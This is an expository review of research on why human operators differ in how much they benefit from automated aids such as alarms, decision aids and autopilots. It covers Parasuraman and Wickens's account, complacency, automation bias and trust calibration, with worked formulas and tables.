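# Individual differences in human-automation interaction: Parasuraman and Wickens's account and the prediction of who benefits

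## What it means to benefit from automation

Human-automation interaction is a field of applied psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines that do part of a job for them. Automation here means technology that selects information, makes decisions or carries out actions that a person would otherwise do, which is nearly the definition in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Examples include autopilots, collision alarms and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays. The operator is the person who uses the automation, supervises it, or takes over when it stops working.

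Two operators often get very different results from the same automation. One makes fewer mistakes than before, while another gains little or does well only until the automation fails. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens explained how operators in general come to depend on automation, and Parasuraman and other colleagues later asked why operators differ. If researchers could predict these differences, employers might use the predictions to select operators, train them, or fit the automation to each person. But "benefit" can mean several things, and studies have not always measured the same one.

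### Two typical laboratory tasks

Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which a person monitors automation while doing something else. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, describe a standard version built by NASA, a computer task that imitates the work of an aircraft crew but does not require trained pilots. The pointers of four gauges fluctuate around a midpoint, and the operator should press a key when one shifts away from the middle. Meanwhile, the operator steers a target with a joystick and switches eight pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 units each. The tanks drain at 800 units a minute by default, and pumps sometimes fail. The operator also receives radio messages over headphones.

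Experimenters can automate some of these tasks, and NASA's later version, the *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)*, keeps that option. In one common arrangement, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used in their 1993 experiment on complacency, the computer monitors the gauges while the person steers and manages the fuel by hand. The computer occasionally misses a deviation, which the operator must then catch without an alarm while doing the other two tasks.

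In the other typical task, the automation gives advice and the person decides. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, describes students who looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second, and about half of them contained a soldier in camouflage. A "contrast detector" then displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The students decided whether there had been a soldier and rated their confidence. Depending on the group, the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the students knew how accurate it was.

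### The basic terms

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automation is right. A detector that correctly classifies 180 of 200 slides has a reliability of 0.90.

Trust is the attitude that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Lee and See call it an attitude because trust does not by itself determine what a person does. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on. People also form expectations before they use a system. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would work with an imperfect detector, the students predicted on average that it would make about 14 errors in 200 slides, while students who expected advice from another person predicted that the person would make about 46.

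Workload is the total demand that an operator's tasks place on them. In the NASA task, the operator rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. The operator then picks the more important scale in each pair, and these choices determine how much each rating counts in the overall score. The score should fall if the computer takes over the fuel pumps.

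Working memory is the capacity to hold and manipulate information over a few seconds. An operator who hears a radio message has to check that it has the right callsign, then remember which radio to retune and to what frequency, while a fuel tank is running low.

Complacency means monitoring automation less than one should, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. For example, after a computer has caught twenty gauge deviations in a row, the operator stops checking the gauges and misses the twenty-first when the computer fails to catch it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper on a questionnaire, lists three elements common to most definitions. A person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm requires, and performs badly as a result. Researchers have often counted a missed or late detection as complacency, but an operator who meets a sensible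 norm for checking the gauges will still miss a failure occasionally.

Automation bias means acting on automated advice, or on the lack of an alert, without adequate checking or despite contrary evidence. A student who saw an empty hillside but answers "present" because of the red circle makes an error of commission, while one who glimpsed a soldier but answers "absent" because of the green circle makes an error of omission. Dzindolet and colleagues open with the example of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon and accepted the first match on the computer's list, which was a beacon near Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The aircraft turned towards it and crashed into a mountain.

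Complacency and automation bias overlap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies of both and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. They found that novices and experts alike show both.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced four terms that the field still uses. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is depending on automation too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after failing to notice that a faulty navigation system was taking them off course. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would help, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will perform afterwards, leaving the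 operator with whatever work remains.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often result from neglecting how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. The alarm gives the right result in about 99% of checks, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false, so it is not unreasonable for an operator to start ignoring them.

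Misuse and disuse are both mismatches between how much an operator relies on automation and how much the automation warrants, and the same kind of person can show either. In the slide task, students who saw the detector's verdict before deciding erred more often by going along with a wrong verdict than by overriding a right one, which Dzindolet and colleagues count as misuse. In a related experiment, students saw the verdict only after giving their own answer, then chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Of the students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI advice, defining "over-reliance" as accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" as rejecting correct advice.

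Parasuraman and Riley also warned that although trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, these factors interact, and "large individual differences make prediction of automation use difficult". Dzindolet and colleagues describe an example from the early 1990s, in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated juice plant for two hours a day over three days. Some tended to keep the plant's subsystems under manual control and others preferred automatic control, and they rarely switched within a session, even after a failure.

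The warning is about use, though, and using an aid doesn't guarantee a benefit, because a person can perform worse with it than without it.

### Benefit as a difference

An operator's benefit from automation is their performance with the aid minus their own performance without it. For a task in which each answer is right or wrong, one can write this for any operator *i* as

*Bᵢ* = *Aᵢ* − *Uᵢ*

where *U* is the operator's unaided accuracy and *A* is their accuracy with the aid. Aided accuracy has two parts, because sometimes the aid is right and sometimes it is wrong:

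*Aᵢ* = *r*·*cᵢ* + (1 − *r*)·*wᵢ*

Here *r* is the aid's reliability, *c* is the operator's accuracy when the aid is right, and *w* is the operator's accuracy when the aid is wrong. An operator who always copies the aid has *c* = 1 and *w* = 0, so is as accurate as the aid.

Two hypothetical operators are each right 80% of the time on their own. One trusts the aid and usually follows it. The other checks it, and so corrects many of its errors but occasionally overrules it when it is right.

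| Operator | Unaided (*U*) | Aid right (*c*) | Aid wrong (*w*) | Benefit at *r* = 0.95 | Benefit at *r* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 | +0.15 | −0.02 |
| Checking | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.70 | +0.12 | +0.06 |

With the better aid, the trusting operator's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.95, and this operator gains more than the checking operator. With the worse aid, the trusting operator would be more accurate without it, while the checking operator still gains. Compared with the checking operator, the trusting one is ahead by 0.05 on each case where the aid is right and behind by 0.40 on each case where it is wrong. The trusting operator therefore gains more only if the aid is right more than eight times for every time it is wrong, which means *r* must be above about 0.89. Because the ranking can reverse without any change in either person,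 who benefits from automation depends on which automation they use.

In the slide task, the students' error rate was 0.13 when the detector was right and 0.27 when it was wrong, so *c* = 0.87 and *w* = 0.73. Dzindolet and colleagues calculated error from a signal-detection curve that takes confidence into account, so these numbers are not simple percentages of slides. They show how much the students' performance depended on the detector, but measuring how much the students gained from it would also require their accuracy without it.

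*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares people's accuracy with and without AI advice in ten datasets, which range from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The reported differences imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the average benefit was roughly 3 points. The gain was small partly because people held on to their first opinion, adopting the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right.

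An ideal operator would have both a high *c* and a high *w*, but that requires telling good advice from bad, which people often do poorly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. With one form of assistance, people adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. Some forms of help were the most useful when the assistant was right but also the most harmful when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence, without the assistant's verdict, helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. So *c* and *w* depend on how the aid presents its advice as well as on who receives it.

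The invented example also simplifies by keeping *c* and *w* fixed while reliability changes. This fits the slide task reasonably well, since the students were more prone to misuse than disuse at all three levels of reliability, although they learned the detector's reliability early and got no running feedback. It may not hold elsewhere. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) reports a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the algorithm makes people correct it less, so *w* falls as *r* rises.

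An operator can benefit from an aid even if the two together do no better than the aid alone. The pair beats the aid only when the errors the operator catches outnumber the correct answers the operator spoils. With the 0.95 aid, neither invented operator achieves this. With the 0.70 aid, the checking operator reaches 0.86, better than either the person or the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, find the same gap in experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied enormously between comparisons, but each comparison averages over its participants, so this variation does not measure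 how much individuals differ.

### Three questions that studies often merge

A third invented operator is an expert who is right 90% of the time unaided, with *c* = 0.98 and *w* = 0.65. With the 0.95 aid, the expert's accuracy is about 0.96, the highest of the three, but the benefit is only +0.06. The trusting operator benefits most, at +0.15, and the checking operator does best when the aid is wrong. A researcher could call any of the three best suited to the automation, depending on the measure.

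The question of who performs best with automation is about *A*, and the answer will often be the people who were already good at the task. Berger and colleagues found that accuracy without AI strongly predicted accuracy with it. An employer who has one post to fill and will certainly provide the aid may need to answer only this question.

Who gains most from automation depends on *B*, the difference between aided performance (*A*) and unaided performance (*U*). A test of working memory might predict *A* only because it predicts *U* equally well, in which case it would not predict *B*. To show that a trait matters for benefit, a study has to find a trait-by-automation interaction, meaning that *B* changes with the trait. This requires a condition without the aid, and it is harder than showing that a trait predicts *A* because *B* inherits the measurement error of both *A* and *U*. There is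 some evidence that working well with an aid takes more than general skill. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Weidmann, who estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, and found that the two abilities were statistically distinct.

*Who copes best when the aid fails?* If the aid keeps running but gives a wrong answer, the relevant measure is *w*. If it stops, the relevant measure is return-to-manual performance, which is how well and how fast the operator takes over. That can be worse than *U*, because an operator who has not been following the task must first work out what is going on. Average accuracy is a poor guide to either. With a 0.95 aid, the trusting and checking operators differ by 0.40 on the cases where the aid is wrong, but this changes average accuracy by only 0.02. Those cases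 are rare, but in a cockpit they may be the reason for having an operator.

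## Parasuraman and Wickens's account, and where the individual enters it

In 2008 Parasuraman and Wickens published *Humans: Still Vital After All These Years of Automation*, one of a series of retrospective articles in the journal *Human Factors*. They review about thirty years of experiments on which parts of a task the automation takes over, how operators respond to alarms that are sometimes wrong, and what happens when automation changes its role during use.

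Their abstract refers to users and operators in general and names no trait on which people differ. Parasuraman and Riley had warned about large individual differences a decade earlier, but most of the research on these differences came from Parasuraman's work with colleagues other than Wickens, including the 2010 model with Manzey, in which an operator's personal characteristics play a role in complacency and automation bias. The general account is still a good place to start, because it identifies what an operator has to do well to gain from automation. If people differ in how well they do those things, they should also differ in how much they gain.

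### Four stages of automation

The first part of the paper builds on a model that Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. They divided the work that automation can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They called the amount of work the automation does within each stage its level. The table below applies the model to a system that helps pilots avoid collisions, extending an example from Wickens's 2021 talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*.

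| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Shows all nearby aircraft | Shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat |
| Analysing it | Draws each aircraft's predicted path | Announces which aircraft will come too close |
| Deciding | Offers options, such as climbing or turning left | Tells the pilot to climb |
| Acting | Climbs if the pilot agrees | Climbs unless the pilot intervenes |

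*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* explains that Parasuraman and colleagues meant designers to use the model iteratively. A designer picks a level of automation for one stage and considers its likely effects on the operator's workload, complacency, skill and situation awareness. After adjusting the level, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how harmful a bad outcome would be, then repeats the process for the other stages.

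Deciding, unlike analysing, requires weighing one outcome against another. Whether two aircraft will pass within three miles of each other has a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet, but whether to divert one of them on an uncertain forecast depends on how one weighs a possible collision against a delay. A recommendation has such a weighting built in. One can infer that two equally skilled operators could gain differently from the same decision aid, because one shares its designer's priorities and the other keeps overruling it.

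### More automation, worse recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined stage and level into a single variable, the degree of automation. It rises when automation takes on a later stage of the task or does more of the work within a stage. In their meta-analysis of experiments that varied it, routine performance improved and workload fell as the degree of automation rose, but return-to-manual performance and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next) got worse. Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

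Wickens gives several reasons for the poor recovery. Complacent operators notice a failure late. People also remember actions less well if they did not choose them, so the operator may notice that something is wrong without understanding what. Manual skill also fades over time. However, Wickens points out that the effect on situation awareness was weak, though statistically significant, and that a correlation does not prove that losing awareness causes the poor recovery.

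One experiment that Wickens describes shows this pattern. Participants steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles using three camera views, a task difficult enough that astronauts need a lot of training for it. They worked either by hand, with an orange line showing the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. They practiced for several hours and then completed six trials in which everything worked. In the seventh, the coordinates were wrong, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot led to the best performance in the routine trials but the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The line alone helped less in the routine trials but did little harm when it failed.

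A little algebra shows how this trade-off could differ between people. Suppose that raising the degree of automation adds *g* to an operator's performance on each routine case and takes away *l* on each case where the automation fails. If a share *f* of all cases are failures, the change pays when

(1 − *f*)·*g* > *f*·*l*, or equivalently *f* < *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose *g* is 0.05 for everyone. An operator who recovers badly, with *l* = 0.45, breaks even when the automation fails in 10% of cases, while one who recovers well, with *l* = 0.20, breaks even at 20%. If the automation fails in 15% of cases, the operator who recovers well should have more automation and the one who recovers badly should have less.

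The experiments compared average performance under different degrees of automation, so they do not show who recovers well. But Wickens's reasons for poor recovery suggest some individual differences that may matter. One is how a person divides attention, since an operator who keeps glancing at the process will notice a failure sooner. Another is how much spare capacity the operator's other tasks leave, because following what the automation does takes effort. A third is the ability to do the task unaided. A skilled operator has less to gain on routine cases, so *g* is smaller, but probably also loses less when the automation fails.

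### Exceptions to the trade-off

Wickens came to think that the trade-off was not inevitable, and in a contribution to *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) called the simple model elegant but perhaps oversimplified. Wickens and colleagues had reported in 2010 that a higher degree of automation could improve routine work without necessarily harming the response to a failure. Wickens suggested that clear displays might explain this, and that training operators to expect failures and understand the automation's logic might also help.

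A later experiment, which Wickens presented in the same 2021 talk, tested the idea about displays. The 48 participants, all with experience of air traffic control, worked for several blocks with an aid that gave good advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft, until it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put one aircraft in the way of another. Half of the participants had only an ordinary radar screen, which shows the airspace from above. The other half also had a side view, which showed the vertical separation between aircraft. Participants without the side view did much worse on this first failure than on routine conflicts. The side view slightly improved routine performance and prevented much of the drop in performance at the failure. The experiment shows that a display can reduce this drop, but it did not include failures of an aid with a lower degree of automation, so it does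 not show that a display removes the trade-off.

A good display might also narrow the differences between operators, depending on why some of them recover badly. A side view should greatly help someone who has lost track of altitudes, but it may do little for someone who is too busy to look at another display.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student decided whether they would conflict. In both groups, the automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six. Students with the higher degree of automation took about 12 seconds longer to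 resolve the missed conflicts, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly from the other group's.

Some researchers doubt the framework itself. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning describe levels-of-automation frameworks as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence" and argue that Kaber's remedies cannot restore that confidence. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model, arguing that simplifying it in some respects and elaborating it in others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The dispute matters for predicting who benefits because two systems with the same degree of automation may require quite different things of the operator, so a trait that predicts good recovery with one might not predict it with the other.

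### Alarms, compliance and reliance

The second part of the 2008 paper covers automated alerts. Parasuraman and Wickens divide an operator's dependence on them into compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not checking when it is silent. They trace both to the alarm threshold the designer chooses.

Signal detection theory explains why reducing an alarm's misses can add false alarms. A collision alarm might predict how close two aircraft will come and sound if the predicted distance is small enough. Because the prediction is uncertain, some safe pairs look dangerous and some dangerous pairs look safe. The theory describes the alarm by its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the difference between the average evidence from dangerous pairs and from safe pairs, relative to the spread within each group. The threshold is how strong the evidence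 must be before the alarm sounds. Better prediction raises sensitivity, which can reduce misses and false alarms together. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested two alarm thresholds on student pilots, who watched for conflicts on a traffic display while steering with a joystick. In each condition of the main comparison, 46 aircraft were on a conflicting course and 34 were not. The alarm caught 36 of the conflicts and gave 10 false alarms with the higher threshold, and caught 42 and gave 16 false alarms with the lower one. It was right in 60 of 80 cases with either threshold, a reliability of 75%.

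But conflicts are far rarer in real airspace. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 aircraft are on a conflicting course, and the alarm catches the same share of conflicts and falsely flags the same share of safe aircraft as in the experiments.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts caught | 78 | 91 |
| Conflicts missed | 22 | 9 |
| False alarms | about 2,910 | about 4,660 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2.6% | 1.9% |
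| Share of silent cases that hide a conflict | 0.31% | 0.17% |
| Reliability | 71% | 53% |

Lowering the threshold catches 13 more conflicts but causes about 1,750 more false alarms. It also makes the alarm much less reliable, though even an alarm that never sounded would have a reliability of 99%. The lower threshold could still be the better choice if missing a conflict is serious enough.

In the cases in the table, an operator has reason to comply less with the low-threshold alarm, because a smaller share of its alerts are real, and to rely on it more, because danger is less likely when it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe found roughly this pattern in pilots, who complied less but steered better when the alarm gave more false alarms. The pilots presumably steered better because they spent less time checking the display while the alarm was silent. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers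 were somewhat justified in accepting extra false alarms.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) got a less favourable result for false alarms. Their 32 students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no aid and some had a perfect one. The others had an aid that was right in 60% of trials, and the experimenters told them which kind of error to expect. One version sounded in all 40 trials with a fault but also in 32 of the 40 without one. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

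The students with the false-alarm version were worse at telling faults from normal readings (*d′* = 2.04) than those with the version that missed faults (2.61) or those with no aid (3.03). They also steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even before any alarm had sounded. They were evidently checking the gauge while the aid was silent, although this version never missed a fault. False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Each group had only about eight students, but a higher rate of false alarms may explain the difference from Wickens and Colcombe's result. The false-alarm version sounded in 80% of trials without a fault, whereas Wickens and Colcombe's low-threshold alarm sounded for 47% of safe aircraft.

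These are differences between groups with different alarms, but the same reasoning suggests how people with the same alarm might differ, perhaps because they have different decision thresholds of their own. Consider an operator who thinks that missing a conflict is *k* times as bad as a needless interruption, and who has no evidence except the alarm. This operator should respond only if more than 1/(1 + *k*) of alarms are real. With *k* = 100, that is about 1%, so the operator should respond to both alarms in the table. With *k* = 45, it is about 2.2%, so the operator should respond to the high-threshold alarm and ignore the low-threshold one. Lowering the alarm's threshold would therefore help the more cautious operator catch conflicts but make the alarm useless to the other.

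Attention allocation would matter mainly when the alarm is silent. An operator who often checks the display can catch many of the conflicts that the alarm misses, but if the alarm almost never misses, the same checking takes attention from other tasks for little benefit. How much the checking interferes with those tasks would depend on the operator's spare capacity. One can also infer that a person's compliance need not predict their reliance. Dixon and colleagues showed that false alarms can lower both, but one cannot tell from a comparison of group averages whether the people who comply most also rely most.

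### How reliable must an aid be?

In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one, usually as +1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below 70%, an aid was more likely to harm performance than to improve it.

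Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of a score, with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero at 65% reliability, but the interval around that estimate ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies had found that an imperfect aid made performance worse. Both came from Wickens's group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in effects. An aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance on one visual search task by about three standard deviations, while another that was right 80% of the time gave no benefit to people operating a simulated drone.

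The 70% figure is therefore an average over very different tasks, and it is also an average over people. An individual's own crossover follows from the equations for benefit. If *U* is a person's unaided accuracy, and *c* and *w* are their accuracy when the aid is right and when it is wrong, the benefit is zero at a reliability of

*r\** = (*U* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

For the trusting operator in the earlier example, the crossover is (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30), or about 74%. For the checking operator it is about 43%, and for the expert about 76%. An aid with a reliability of 70% would help the checking operator and harm the other two. The formula holds for anyone whose *c* and *w* stay constant as reliability changes. It also shows why skill could raise or lower the crossover. A higher *U* raises it, so better operators need a more reliable aid to benefit. But if their skill also helps them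 catch the aid's errors, *w* rises too, which lowers the crossover.

People often fail to benefit even from aids well above 70%. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which an aid with a *d′* of 3 gave people its judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People combined this advice with their own judgements so poorly that their results were close to those of the least efficient strategies the researchers had modelled. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently. The researchers attribute the result to disuse, which suggests that many participants had a low *c*.

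Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to sort shapes that lay between an ellipse and a circle. Each student worked without an aid, with one that was right 82% of the time, and with one that was right half of the time. Even correct suggestions generally left the efficiency of their decisions unchanged. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded four students who had been right less than half of the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, reasoning that these students were not actively engaged. This exclusion is reasonable in a study of how people process advice, but people who follow an aid too readily would also be expected to score low on those trials, so a study of individual differences would need to keep them.

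### Automation that adapts

The third part of the 2008 paper concerns adaptive automation, which changes how much it does while the operator is working. For example, it might take over the fuel pumps when radio traffic gets heavy and hand them back afterwards. In a contribution to the 2013 article by Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman traces the idea to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960 and credits a US Navy research programme with starting the experiments that tested it. In those experiments, adaptive automation could partly relieve uneven workload, complacency and loss of situation awareness. Parasuraman and Wickens left open when the system should decide to make a change and when the operator should. Automation is usually called adaptable when the operator decides.

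Individual differences become a practical matter when a system has to estimate an operator's workload. In the same article, the psychologist Glenn Wilson explains that a system can do this from brain, heart and eye signals, which is useful when the operator is mostly monitoring and does little the system could observe. A program learns to recognise the signals of high workload, typically from recordings of that operator or of a group of similar people. Help at the wrong moment can interfere with the operator's work and add to the load.

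Griffiths and colleagues tried a simpler measure in their air traffic experiment. Every three minutes they asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10, then tested whether the ratings predicted how well each student dealt with later automation failures. When a student rated their workload one point above their own average, their odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75, and the same difference in fatigue lowered the odds by a factor of 1.40. Differences between students predicted less. Students with higher average fatigue resolved somewhat fewer conflicts, but average workload and average trust had no significant effect on accuracy with the two groups combined.

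About 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a missed conflict, and 85% of the variation in how long they took, was within students rather than between them. Passing states may explain less than this, because each student met only six failures and the figures also include chance and differences between the failures. Still, the figures limit what one could predict from a stable trait in a task like this. The states were not dependable predictors either. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students responded more slowly after their trust rose. In the new experiment, a rise in trust had no significant effect on speed and went with better accuracy.

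Presumably, how much an operator benefits from adaptive automation depends on how well its trigger matches their spare capacity. Suppose the system takes over a task whenever an operator's workload rating reaches 7. Someone who copes well at 8 loses control of the task unnecessarily, while someone who starts to struggle at 5 gets help too late. The operator's unaided ability also matters, because the system will eventually hand the task back. Letting operators choose when to switch would avoid the fixed trigger, but they would have to notice their own overload while busy.

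## Trust: what people bring and what they learn

In the earlier example, the trusting operator gained more than the checking operator from a good aid but did worse with a poor one. If real operators differ in this way, a questionnaire about trust might predict who will benefit from a given system. It can do so only if a person's general attitude to automation affects their trust in the particular system, that trust affects how they use it, and how they use it affects their results.

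### Three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers from 2002 to 2013 and divided the variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is the trust a person brings to automation in general. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the same driver may trust a lane-keeping system on a dry motorway but not in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, at first from its reputation or from similar systems, and later from watching it work.

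Propensity to trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation before knowing a particular system, belongs to the dispositional layer. Studies conflict on whether people who trust other people more also trust automation more. Pearson and colleagues (2016) gave 126 students statements such as "I believe in human goodness", and those who agreed more also put more trust in both an automated aid and a human one. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, Tang, Lu and You (2026) found that among 30 young men about to use a driving simulator, those who trusted people more trusted the automation less (*r* = −0.42). It therefore seems safer to ask people about automation directly. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) compares the two tendencies in 669 people and derives a short scale specifically for technology.

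Pearson and colleagues also give an example of the situational layer, since students who reported a higher workload trusted the automated aid less. But the students rated their workload after the task, so those who distrusted the aid may have made more work for themselves by checking it.

Merritt and Ilgen (2008), in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, tried to separate what people bring from what they learn. About 250 students searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons and could use an automatic screener. Students perceived equally good screeners differently, and these perceptions accounted for 52% of the variation in trust beyond what the screeners' actual characteristics explained. This figure may overstate the role of the person, because someone who has just described a screener as accurate will probably also say they trust it.

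The students answered the same six questions about trust early on and again later. The two sets of answers related differently to other variables, so Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the questions had measured two kinds of trust, one dispositional and one based on experience with the machine. A researcher who asks about trust only at the end of an experiment is therefore not measuring the trust that participants brought to it.

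### How experience revises a first impression

A simple model shows how the first kind of trust could turn into the second. Suppose a person initially expects the aid to be right in a share *p₀* of cases, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from *n₀* earlier cases. The person then sees the aid succeed *s* times and fail *e* times. If each error counts *m* times as much as a success, the person now expects a reliability of

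*T* = (*n₀p₀* + *s*) / (*n₀* + *s* + *m*·*e*)

With *m* = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the person weights the first impression and the new evidence by how many cases each is worth. The table shows three invented people, each with a first impression worth 10 cases, using an aid that is right 70% of the time.

| Person | At first | After 20 cases | After 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
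| Expects a lot | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Expects little | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Expects a lot, counts each error three times | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The first two people differ by 0.40 at the start but by only 0.04 after 100 cases. If trust works roughly like this, a questionnaire on propensity should predict trust best on the first day and less well as people gain experience. This decline is slower when the first impression is firmer. Someone who also started at 0.90, but whose impression was worth 200 cases, would still expect a reliability of 0.83 after 100 cases.

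The model assumes that people notice errors, which they may not. A baggage screener who follows the aid and misses a knife might never find out, and so count the case as a success. In the model, trust is also only expected reliability, and the order of successes and errors makes no difference.

Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, found that people's trust in a highly automated car rose over their first interactions, dipped after a malfunction and then recovered. Transparency about the system prevented the dip, possibly because an error people can explain changes their view of the whole system less.

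Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015), in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, tested whether people who expect automation to be trustworthy calibrate their trust better or worse than others. In their experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. People with high expectations were more sensitive to changes in reliability, both decreases and increases. In terms of the model, they behaved as if their first impressions counted for fewer cases.

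The difference disappeared when the researchers changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. Pop and colleagues suggest that blaming errors on something outside the automation helps people learn when it is more or less reliable. For example, a screener who thinks the aid misses weapons because some bags are cluttered can keep trusting it with the others, while one who thinks the aid is simply bad has no reason to treat some bags differently. This is encouraging because it means that people who expect little of automation can learn to adjust to it. But Pop and colleagues inferred calibration from ratings of trust and perceived reliability, so someone whose ratings closely follow the aid's reliability might still not find more weapons.

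### The perfect automation schema

Some researchers have proposed that people hold a more specific belief, the perfect automation schema, that automation works either almost perfectly or not at all. This would explain why people who start with great faith in a machine sometimes abandon it after a few errors. The students in the camouflage experiment who expected far fewer errors from a detector than from a person had that initial faith. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues point out in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence that people in general think this way. The conflict would be less puzzling if only some people hold the belief.

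Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, developed a questionnaire that measures the two halves of the belief, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, on separate scales. All-or-none thinking is the view that an automated system that makes mistakes is no good. In two studies, participants filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect aids and reported their trust. The two scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after the aid made errors, but people with high expectations did not, so Merritt and colleagues suggested treating the two as separate traits.

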